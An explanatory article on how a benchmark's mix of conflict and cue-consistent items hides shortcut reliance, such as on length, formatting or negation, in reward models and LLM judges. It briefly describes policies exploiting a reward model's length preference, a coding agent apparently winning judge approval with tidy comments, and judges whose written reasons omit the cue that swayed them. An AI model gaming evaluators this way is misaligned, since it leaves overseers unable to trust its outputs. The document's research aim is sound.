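# How the mix of items in a benchmark hides shortcut reliance in AI judges and reward models

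## Evaluators, preference pairs and surface cues

In AI research, an evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers rely on evaluators because much of what they want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a sound legal memo, has no answer key, and people cannot read everything the models write. Researchers test evaluators on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with verdicts already decided. A surface feature such as length can make the resulting scores misleading. If the better answer is also the longer one on most items, an evaluator that picks the longer answer will score well even if it cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

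### Reward models and LLM judges

Most evaluators are either reward models or LLM judges. A reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns a number. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, describes the usual training method. Developers copy an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on people's choices between responses. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide which response is better, or whether a single response is acceptable. It returns a verdict, often with written reasons.

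The line between judges and reward models is no longer sharp. A developer can give a judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and turn the judge's true-or-false verdicts into a score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divide by the sum of the positive weights. For example, if a rubric has criteria worth 5 and 3 and a penalty of −2, a response that meets the first criterion and incurs the penalty gets (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained grades the responses itself, guided by rubrics.

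Training is probably the most far-reaching use of evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training, or policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Evaluators are also used after training. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to one prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues also had judges guide the revision of drafts and steer beam search, a procedure that extends the most promising partial answers and drops the rest. Evaluators can also simply grade work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade legal drafts that practising lawyers also graded. Finally, a judge can act as a filter that flags a dangerous instruction or broken code before anyone acts on it.

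Some of these settings involve *oversight use*, which means relying on an evaluator's verdict about AI outputs that people will not fully check. For example, a firm's coding agent might propose a thousand changes a night, with an AI judge approving most of them and passing a handful to an engineer. If the judge approves a bad change, the firm may not discover the mistake for weeks, if at all.

### Preference pairs and pairwise accuracy

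The raw material for training and testing evaluators is the preference pair: a prompt, a better response (the "chosen" one) and a worse response (the "rejected" one). To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B). The probability that A beats B is then

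P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that the reward model assigns to the chosen response depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the chosen response scores 1 point higher, and 95% when it scores 3 points higher. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

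This procedure doesn't take into account why the chosen response won, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses lowers the penalty, whether it is factual accuracy or bullet points. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, and that a larger sample does not fix this. For example, a reward function that relies on length and one that relies on substance can fit the same choices as long as length and substance are correlated in the data.

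Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, and random guessing gets 50%. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a later benchmark, RewardBench 2, that offers four responses per prompt instead of two, so guessing there gets 25%. Pairwise accuracy ignores margins, so a win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by ten points. It also covers only the responses in the benchmark. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) points out that RewardBench and similar benchmarks test whether a reward model ranks one given response above another. A policy in training may write responses very different from both.

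### Cues and shortcut reliance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and varied styles, gives an example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores three responses to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. In this thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until somebody looks.

| Response | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
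| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The correct concept here is superposition, not entanglement, which concerns linked particles. This reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, only 0.01 above the wrong one. Adding a clause to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Under a Bradley-Terry model, these scores give the correct answer a 46% chance of beating the longer wrong one.

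A *cue* is a surface feature, such as length, formatting or a negation, that an evaluator can detect without judging the content. *Shortcut reliance* is the degree to which an evaluator's verdict follows a cue instead of the quality it is meant to judge. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a paper on judges that grade speech, describes much the same idea, in which an easily observed property shapes the judgment more than the quality does. In the cat example, the cue is length, and pairing the short correct answer with the long wrong one creates a *conflict item*, a test item on which following the cue gives the wrong answer.

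On a *cue-consistent item*, following the cue gives the right answer. Moving the clause to the correct sentence creates such an item. If the clause again adds 0.19, the long correct answer scores about 4.67 and the short wrong one 4.47. The evaluator gets the item right by a comfortable margin, and the count of correct items doesn't reveal that the word "superposition" contributed almost nothing.

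Whether an item is cue-consistent or a conflict item depends on the cue. Suppose an item pairs a long, plain-text wrong answer with a short right answer that has headings. It is a conflict item for length and a cue-consistent item for formatting. The pair of short cat sentences is neither for length, because both sentences have the same number of words.

The gap between 0.01 and 0.19 is a reasonable illustration of how shortcut reliance affects scores, but one example proves little. It involves a single reward model from 2024, and the extra clause adds a true remark, which a generous reader might give some credit.

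LLM judges take shortcuts too. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, list the documented ones: position (which response comes first), verbosity, and self-preference (favouring the judge's own writing). They also ran an experiment in which they attached invented labels to pairs of responses and then swapped them. One set of labels dated one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. Swapping these dates changed how often GPT-4o picked the first response by 30 percentage points on factual questions. The shift was 71 points when Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its written reasons. Both models are old, and newer ones may well be less easily swayed by such labels. Still, reading a judge's explanations seems to be an unreliable way to detect shortcuts.

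### Why cues agree with the labels

If length had nothing to do with the labels, an evaluator that followed length would score 50% and everyone would notice. The trouble starts because cues and labels tend to agree, and part of the reason is how people build benchmarks. Writing a good answer and a subtly bad answer to the same prompt is expensive. It is cheaper, as Liu and colleagues observe, to let a strong language model write the better response and a weak one the worse. The chat section of RewardBench has pairs like this: GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, Llama 2 Chat 70B against Guanaco 13B, Tulu 2 DPO 70B against the older Davinci-003. The labels are fine. GPT-4 Turbo really does give better answers than Alpaca 7B. But models of such different strength also write in different styles, and an evaluator that recognises the manner of a strong model can pick the winner without checking a single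 claim. (Other parts of RewardBench avoid the problem by design. The coding items, for instance, pair correct code with buggy code.)

How closely response length tracks the labels varies a good deal between benchmarks, so it has to be measured for each one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a classifier on response lengths alone. It predicted the human label 77% of the time on a set of easy RewardBench pairs, 62% on MT-Bench and 59% on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. On JudgeBench and on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, its accuracy was at or barely above chance.

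The labellers are the other source of agreement. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers compare legal drafts that a model had written to three levels of quality, and the better drafts were mostly longer. The researchers then regenerated the lower-quality drafts to be longer than the better ones, and brought lawyers back for 300 matched comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better draft was associated with length. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good draft as much as brevity hurts it. It also does not show that the lawyers were wrong to care about length, since a thorough memo needs more words to cover edge cases.

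Formatting influences evaluators in a similar way. *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking of models changed when LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its votes for length and markdown (the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text). *From Lists to Emojis* finds that preference models also favour links, bold text and emojis.

Other data sets show a weaker preference for longer responses. In the preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and length alone cannot separate the two. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators liked longer responses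 until they became repetitive. People generally prefer longer answers, but the size of the effect depends heavily on who is labelling and what they are labelling.

Even a modest bias in preference labels can do harm, because a reward model may exaggerate it. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that annotators tended to prefer longer, well-structured responses. It balanced its training pairs by length out of concern that the reward model would over-weight those features and neglect content. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained a policy with a reward model whose English training data favoured longer responses. The policy's responses grew well beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data, and the paper suggests that the policy may have been exploiting this preference.

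So a cue can enter both the training data, where the evaluator learns it, and the test data, where using it raises the evaluator's score. When the cue correlates with the preferred answer in the same direction in both, the test cannot reveal the evaluator's reliance on it.

Most benchmarks report a single accuracy figure for all their items, the *headline accuracy*. An evaluator that judges content and one that follows a cue can have the same headline accuracy, and their scores differ only when the items change. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 LLM judges on easy pairs and on LLMBar's adversarial items, which are designed so that the superficially better answer is the worse one. The median judge agreed with the human label on 89% of the easy pairs. On the adversarial items, the same judges averaged 45.6%, which is worse than guessing.

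## How the share of conflict items sets the headline score

The judges Mukherjee and Sitaram tested were right on about 89% of easy pairs and 46% of adversarial ones. If they had pooled the two sets, the same judges would have scored roughly 85% with nine easy pairs for each adversarial one, and roughly 67% with equal numbers of each.

### The mixture formula

Take a benchmark of N items and a single cue, and suppose for now that the cue favours one of the two responses on every item. The conflict share is c, so there are cN conflict items and (1 − c)N cue-consistent ones. Write A₊ for an evaluator's accuracy on the cue-consistent items and A₋ for its conflict accuracy. It gets (1 − c)N × A₊ + cN × A₋ items right. Dividing by N gives the headline accuracy:

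A = (1 − c)A₊ + cA₋

Rearranging the formula gives A = A₊ − c(A₊ − A₋), where A₊ − A₋ is the cue gap. When c is small, the headline score is close to A₊ however large the gap is. An evaluator that always follows the cue and ignores the content of the responses has A₊ = 100% and A₋ = 0%, so it scores 1 − c, or 95% at c = 0.05.

Medical researchers have long used this formula. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) gives a test's accuracy as its accuracy on sick people times the share who are sick, plus its accuracy on healthy people times the share who are healthy. Its example is an exercise test for coronary disease that catches about 60% of sick patients and correctly clears about 91% of healthy ones. In a study of 350 patients, 65% of them sick, the test was right 71% of the time. It would be right about 89% of the time if 5% of patients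 were sick, and 63% if 90% were. Grunau and Linn stress that researchers choose the share of sick people in such a study, for reasons like budget and convenience. Benchmark designers also choose c, the share of conflict items, often without realizing it.

Some items are neutral, meaning that the cue is tied (both responses are equally long, say). If a share n of the items is neutral and the evaluator's accuracy on them is A₀, the formula becomes

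A = (1 − c − n)A₊ + cA₋ + nA₀

An evaluator that only follows the cue gets every conflict item wrong and guesses on neutral items, so it scores 1 − c − n/2, where c and n are the shares of conflict and neutral items. RM-Bench shows how a designer can control this score. Liu and colleagues wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown) and compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. Of the nine comparisons, three are cue-consistent, three are neutral and three are conflict items, so an evaluator that always picks the more elaborate style gets 50%.

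It can be hard to build pairs in which a shortcut favours neither answer. In the chat part of RM-Bench, the detailed right answers average 351 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the detailed wrong answers average 406. These pairs are matched on style, but the wrong answers are longer on average, so the pairs aren't neutral for a judge that prefers longer answers.

### Ranking reversals

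Consider two invented evaluators. X gets 98% of cue-consistent items right and 40% of conflict items. Y gets 88% of both.

| Conflict share | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 88% |
| 0.17 | 88.1% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 69% | 88% |

X leads by 7 points on the first benchmark and trails by 19 on the last. The two scores are equal when 98 − 58c = 88, or c = 10/58 ≈ 0.17. A reversal like this can happen only if one evaluator is better on cue-consistent items and the other is better on conflict items, because an evaluator that is better on both leads at every mix.

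Real judges do change rank in this way, at least when researchers sort items by the type of error in the worse answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges. On 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 80.5%. But where the worse answer left out a necessary qualification, Sonnet was right only 59.2% of the time, 11 points below Haiku. Across the seven judges, the ranking on omissions was close to the reverse of the ranking on invented facts (rank correlation −0.86). With only seven judges, the exact correlation shouldn't carry much weight. Still, the top judge on a benchmark full of omissions would probably differ from the top judge on one full of invented facts.

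A headline accuracy also can't be worked backwards. The formula has two unknown accuracies, and the headline supplies one equation. At c = 0.05, a headline of 95.1% is compatible with any conflict accuracy from 2% to 100%. The lower limit comes from supposing that the evaluator got every cue-consistent item right. Those items contribute 95 points, and the conflict items then have to supply only the remaining 0.1. In general,

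A₋ ≥ (A − (1 − c)) / c

so a headline guarantees some conflict accuracy only when it beats the pure cue-follower's score. A headline of 99% at c = 0.05 would guarantee at least 80% on the conflict items.

A second benchmark with a different conflict share would give a second equation. X's scores of 95.1% and 69% differ by 26.1 points over a change in c of 0.45, and dividing 26.1 by 0.45 recovers the cue gap of 58. This works only if A₊ and A₋ stay fixed as c changes, and in people they don't. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, reviews experiments with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may itself spell a different colour. When word and colour agreed on most trials, the estimated influence of the word was 0.56. When they conflicted on most trials, it fell to 0.30 while the estimate for colour naming barely changed, so people evidently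 learned to ignore the word.

A reward model with fixed weights, scoring one response at a time, can't adapt to the mix like this. But the conflict items in one benchmark may be harder than those in another, and then the subtraction gives a wrong answer. Splitting a single benchmark by cue and scoring each part separately is safer, and it also lets researchers reweight the parts to any share of conflict items, c.

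### Two models of how a cue acts

Suppose researchers split the items and find that X scores 98% and 40%. They know the size of the cue gap but not yet how X would perform without the cue, which depends on how the cue affects its verdicts.

In an *override model*, the evaluator follows the cue with probability h, whatever the content. Otherwise it judges the content and is right with probability s. Then

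A₊ = h + (1 − h)s

A₋ = (1 − h)s

and the cue gap is exactly h. For X, h is 0.58 and s is 0.40/0.42, or about 95%. For Y, h is zero and s is 88%. On this account X is the better judge of content, but it doesn't judge content on 58% of the items.

The model's prediction for neutral items, where the cue favors neither answer, depends on how the evaluator handles the tie. If it picks at random whenever it would have followed the cue, its accuracy is h/2 + (1 − h)s, halfway between A₊ and A₋, or 69% for X. If it uses its judgment instead, its accuracy is s, or 95% for X.

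The override model is related to process dissociation, a method that the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 to separate automatic from deliberate influences on memory. According to Balota, the method compares conditions in which the two influences work together with conditions in which they work against each other. These correspond to cue-consistent and conflict items.

Psychologists have also tried the opposite order of events. Mertens, Voss and Radev (2018), in *ABrox*, compare a model in which the automatic response comes first, as in the override model, with one in which it steps in only after deliberate control has failed. Applied to an evaluator, the judgment-first version has a probability C that judgment settles the item correctly, and a probability F of following the cue when it doesn't. The equations, which *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*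 sets out for a test of visual perspective, become

A₊ = C + (1 − C)F

1 − A₋ = (1 − C)F

For X this gives C = 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 and F = 0.97. Both versions fit X's results perfectly because each has two adjustable numbers and there are only two accuracies to fit. But they predict different accuracies if developers removed the cue's influence. With the cue first, X would be right 95% of the time. With judgment first, X would be right 69% of the time, because it would judge only 38% of the items correctly and get half of the rest right by chance.

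Both versions assume that the cue and the judgment operate independently. Balota calls this probably the most problematic assumption in Jacoby's method, and critics have reported correlated estimates of the two influences. The assumption also looks doubtful for evaluators, because a judge that can't identify which of two proofs is valid has more reason to rely on their length than one that has found the error.

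An *additive model* allows for this. Here the evaluator forms a noisy impression of how much better the right answer is. Call the average impression m. The cue adds a constant b when it favours the right answer and subtracts b when it favours the wrong one, and the evaluator is right if the total comes out above zero. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, with cumulative distribution function Φ, this is a probit model:

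A₊ = Φ(m + b)

A₋ = Φ(m − b)

A₀ = Φ(m)

X's accuracies imply m = 0.90 and b = 1.15, which predicts 82% on neutral items. The predictions for X are far enough apart to be worth testing:

| Model | X on neutral items |
|---|---|
| Override, with a coin toss on ties | 69% |
| Judgment first | 69% |
| Additive | 82% |
| Override, with judgment on ties | 95% |

The prediction for Y is 88% under both the override and additive models, because Y has no cue gap. So accuracies on conflict and cue-consistent items together still don't show whether X or Y judges content better. Neutral items would help, and benchmarks that pair every style with every other style include them.

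Another test is to compare easy and hard pairs. The cue gap is h on both in the override model, but in the additive model it shrinks as the right answer becomes more clearly better. With b at 1.15, the gap is 75 points when the evaluator sees no difference in quality (m = 0), 58 points at m = 0.90 and only 3 points at m = 3. A benchmark whose wrong answers contain obvious errors could therefore make a badly biased evaluator look almost unbiased, even with many conflict items.

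The additive model seems more natural for reward models, where a cue can raise the score directly, as the extra clause did in the Schrödinger's cat example. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar model for LLM judges. It models a judge's grades or preferences with a regression in which each suspected influence, such as the difference in length between two responses, adds its own term to a hidden score. For pairwise choices, a logistic curve can replace the normal curve. The worked examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure any actual judge.

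### How few conflict items there are

Even a correct model is of little use when there are too few conflict items to fit it to. A benchmark of 1,000 items with c = 0.05 has only 50 conflict items. If the evaluator's true conflict accuracy is 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 points. A 95% interval then runs from roughly 36% to 64%, which is too wide to distinguish an evaluator that relies heavily on the cue from a mediocre one that relies on it only a little.

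A headline score of 95% on 1,000 items looks precise, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. But measuring conflict accuracy with a standard error of 2 points would take 625 conflict items, which at c = 0.05 means a benchmark of 12,500 items.

The usual formula is also unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If an evaluator gets all 50 conflict items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an evaluator with a true error rate of 6% would get all 50 right about one time in twenty. Dubois and colleagues warn that intervals based on the central limit theorem often understate the uncertainty when data are scarce. They recommend Bayesian models, which can also account for related items. This matters for benchmarks like RM-Bench, whose chat part has 129 prompts with three conflict comparisons each, or 387 in all. If those comparisons were independent, the standard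 error at 50% accuracy would be 2.5 points. If the three comparisons from each prompt always came out the same way, it would be 4.4 points.

Collecting more items in the same way reduces the sampling error but doesn't change c. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a simple model of biased data collection. A person draws examples from a balanced pool, in which a cue is right half the time. Whenever the cue and the label conflict, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. The finished data set has 1 − r conflicting examples for every consistent one, so the cue is right on 1/(2 − r) of the examples and c is the remaining share. Neither share depends on the size of the data set. Discarding half the conflicting examples gives c = 1/3, and discarding about 95% of them gives c = 0.05.

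### Several cues at once

Responses differ in length, formatting, tone and much else, and each of these cues has its own conflict share. If length and formatting each favour one response in every item, a benchmark has four kinds of item: those where both cues favour the correct response, only length does, only formatting does, or neither does. The headline score is the average of the accuracies on these four kinds, weighted by each kind's share of the benchmark.

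Suppose an evaluator follows the additive model with m = 0.90, and length and formatting each shift its impression by 0.6. It is right 98% of the time when both cues favour the right answer and 38% of the time when both favour the wrong one. When the cues oppose each other, the shifts cancel and it is right 82% of the time, just as if there were no cues. Its accuracy on the conflict items for length alone is therefore 82% if the short right answers all have the better formatting and 38% if they all have the worse formatting, even though its reliance on length is the same.

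Cues do conflict in practice. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing personal conflicts, in cases where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. The answers that endorsed this person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. If an evaluator favors both flattery and length, the two preferences would partly cancel on such questions, and a test on these answers could understate both.

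Benchmarks can separate cues by design, but only if they include enough combinations of them. None of RM-Bench's three styles is a short answer with Markdown, so length and formatting never favor opposite answers. The Markdown versions are longer than the plain ones. In the safety part, the right answers average 172 tokens in detailed plain text and 385 with Markdown. An evaluator that prefers the Markdown version may be responding to the headings or only to the extra 213 tokens.

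Covering every combination of cues soon takes too many items. Five two-way cues make 32 kinds of item, so even a perfectly balanced benchmark of 1,000 has only about 31 of each. At 50% accuracy, the standard error for each kind would be about 9 points. A regression with one term per cue needs far fewer items, but it assumes that the effects are additive.

### When following a cue is reasonable

A cue that is right 95% of the time is good evidence, so using it is not always a defect. Suppose an evaluator's own judgment is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the cue's. The cue is right and the judgment wrong on 19% of items, and the judgment is right and the cue wrong on 4%. So when the two disagree, the cue is right 83% of the time. An evaluator that ignored the cue would score 80%, when it could have scored 95% by following it.

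An evaluator that can weigh evidence does better still by using Bayes' rule to add log((1 − c)/c) to the log-odds in favour of the response that the cue supports. This adjustment is 2.94 at c = 0.05, zero at c = 0.5 and −2.94 at c = 0.95. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 2.94 corresponds to a 95% chance of winning. So a reward model that learns from pairs with c = 0.05 to add about 3 points for the cue has learned correctly from its training data. The adjustment is wrong only if developers use the model where c is different.

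A cue is *informative* if it predicts the right answer in a given dataset, and *dependable* if it will keep predicting it where the evaluator is used. A benchmark's conflict share measures only how informative the cue is on that benchmark.

Researchers who study language data disagree about which correlations count as "spurious". Gardner and colleagues argue that tests of language understanding should be *competency problems*, which they define as problems where no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. The word is useful if the only goal is to sort reviews into positive and negative. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a test of understanding shouldn't let a model succeed by spotting it. By this strict standard, a preference benchmark would need c =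 0.5 for every cue.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. In the paper's toy example, reviewers write about pizza or sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly praise goes with pizza. The rule "pizza means positive, sushi means negative" is right (1 + α)/2 of the time, so it is right on 95% of reviews when α = 0.9. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α could be −0.9, and the same rule would be right on only 5%. It is much harder to imagine a group of reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism.

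Changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them would not change the label.

A balanced data set also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Eisenstein shows that if a grammar uses negation exactly half the time, "delicious" and "isn't" can each be uninformative alone, even though changing either one flips the meaning. Such exact balance is very rare, so nearly every feature of real text is informative to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which of these correlations threaten a system takes knowledge of the task, not just statistics. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone hoping to certify an evaluator by balancing cues mechanically.

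Negation is an informative but unreliable cue in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Crowd workers who wrote contradictions for these data sets often used words like "not", so negation predicted contradiction. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), this correlation is absent from text written under more natural conditions.

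Eisenstein's editing test works well for formatting, since adding headings to a wrong answer doesn't make it right. Length is harder to handle, because padding an answer with empty sentences shouldn't improve its grade, but a good legal memo needs some of its length. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features on which the label partly depends are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Neither Gardner's standard nor a demand that verdicts never change with the feature is right for such features. Lamparth and colleagues put length in this group, because longer answers can be more comprehensive and can also contain more hedging. An evaluator that gave length no weight might therefore be a worse judge.

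For an AI judge that approves code changes overnight, it matters whether tidy comments, for example, will still accompany correct code next month as they did in the benchmark. They may well do so if the same coding agent keeps working in the same way. But if developers train the agent on the judge's verdicts, tidy comments become a way to win approval whether or not the code is correct, and c can rise.

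## Finding the cues that a benchmark rewards

Researchers can calculate the conflict share only for cues they have thought of. Sometimes they find a cue by reading the items. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in the maths section of RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer inside \boxed{}, which draws a box around it, and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". The conflict share for this cue is zero, so an evaluator that looks for the box and ignores the mathematics would score 100%.

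Wu and colleagues then swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning, which turned every item into a conflict item. At least one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, a cue gap of at least 22 points. A model that relied only on the box would have scored zero, so this one was also responding to something else in the solutions, quite possibly the mathematics.

Most cues appear in only some of a benchmark's items. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, pairs each question with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The word "no" appears in about 25% of the correct answers and 6% of the wrong ones. A person reading the answers could easily miss this difference, but a simple classifier picks it up.

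### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a simple classifier that is given only part of each item, such as the answer without the question. If it beats chance on a task that should require the missing part, the part it was given contains cues that predict the label.

The method became well known through natural language inference, in which a model must judge how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to a first (the premise). In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier could get about 67% on SNLI, a large inference data set, from the hypothesis alone. Guessing gets about a third, and nobody should be able to do better without seeing the premise. Adam Poliak and colleagues extended the finding to ten inference data sets in the same year. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and applies the same idea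 to TruthfulQA.

Their audit covers 790 questions with two answers each, or 1,580 answers in total. For each answer, they computed six features without looking at the question: the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length, and the share of words that are distinct. They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these features into a probability that the answer is correct. They split the questions into five groups, keeping both answers to a question in the same group. They trained the regression on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing.

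This classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Namjoo and colleagues note that the best model on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard scored 66.9% in May 2026. The comparison is loose because the leaderboard models, unlike the classifier, have to deal with the questions, but it still reflects badly on the benchmark.

They also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.715. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, even if the two come from different questions. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier labels four of the six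 answers correctly, an accuracy of 67%.

Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the cut-off and on how common each label is. On OpenBookQA, another benchmark in the audit, the six-feature classifier was highly accurate, but always giving the more common label would have been about as accurate. Neither accuracy nor AUC measures 1 − c, the score of an evaluator that always follows the cue, because an evaluator compares two answers to the same question. To get the conflict share for the six features combined, one would count the questions on which the classifier scores the wrong answer higher.

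Most of the signal in TruthfulQA comes from negation. Dropping both negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592. The word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no wrong ones.

As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, this pattern has an innocent explanation, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. For example, a truthful model should say that nothing in particular happens to people who break a mirror. Negation also fails Eisenstein's test for a harmless feature, since removing "not" from a sentence usually changes whether it is true. Still, the researchers argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't make the right answers so easy to guess, and that seems right. Denials are often correct in TruthfulQA because of how its makers chose the questions, so a judge that favors denials would do well there and badly on claims that are surprising and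 true.

HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with made-up ones, is a much worse case. The six-feature classifier reaches an AUC of 0.973, mostly because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. HaluBench, a later benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the classifier reaches 0.971 on those. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, it reaches 0.821, while word count alone reaches only 0.710. The classifier barely beats chance on BoolQ (0.525) and PIQA (0.509).

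The longer answer is usually wrong in HaluEval QA but usually right in the easy RewardBench pairs. A judge that favors long answers would therefore lose points on the first and gain them on the second, and its average over the two could look ordinary.

A low AUC is weaker evidence than a high one, because it rules out only the cues that the chosen features can express. On SNLI the six features reach an AUC of just 0.591, although classifiers that use the words of the hypothesis do much better. The six features also don't capture whether the answer to a maths problem has a box around it. An answer-only classifier can't detect cues that involve the question either, such as a tendency for right answers to repeat the question's wording.

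A stronger classifier will generally find more signal, but it also makes it harder to say what the signal is. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the TruthfulQA answer choices without the questions. It scored 83%. But a language model can draw on factual knowledge, which isn't a shortcut. For example, it can recognise "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as false without seeing any question.

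### A benchmark that audited itself

It would be better if benchmark designers ran such checks before release, as Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did for *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user would like. They had Gemini 3 Flash write two responses, one to follow a list of the user's wishes and one to ignore it.

To check for shortcuts, Ma and colleagues trained two classifiers on style alone. One uses the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other uses five measurements, including length and punctuation. Across three subject areas, the classifiers distinguished chosen from rejected responses with 61% to 65% accuracy. The researchers count this as a pass because neither classifier got above 65%.

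That reading is generous. The smallest area has 767 pairs, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so the standard error at 50% is about 4 points. All six results are at least three standard errors above chance. In the arts area, the function-word classifier scored 65.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% as a judge, though the classifier had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own responses. Namjoo and colleagues treat 68.9% on TruthfulQA as serious leakage. There doesn't seem to be an agreed threshold, but designers who report the audit figure at least let readers choose their own.

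A different test by Ma and colleagues provides better evidence. They had a language model reword every response while keeping its meaning, and rescored the benchmark with six reward models. No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.1 points. If the reward models had relied on particular turns of phrase, rewording should have lowered their accuracy. The result is weaker evidence against reliance on length or the order of points, which a paraphrase may well preserve.

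The reward models didn't see the user's profile, yet several scored 70% or more. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between personal wishes and what most people want from an answer. Human raters also gave the rejected responses somewhat lower marks for general helpfulness, for example 4.30 against 4.97 out of 5 in society and culture. So a model could beat chance here by recognising general quality, without using a shortcut or personalising its judgements.

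### Letting a language model propose the cues

Both of these audits tested features that the researchers had picked in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, hand that job to a language model. Their discovery procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without the labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether a response has more than 300 words.
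2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code does what the description says, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. The program also merges near-duplicates.
3. The program runs each line of code on the labelled examples and applies Fisher's exact test. This gives the probability of seeing at least so strong an association between pattern and label if the two were unrelated.
4. Patterns that pass have to pass again on the 30% of examples that the researchers held back.

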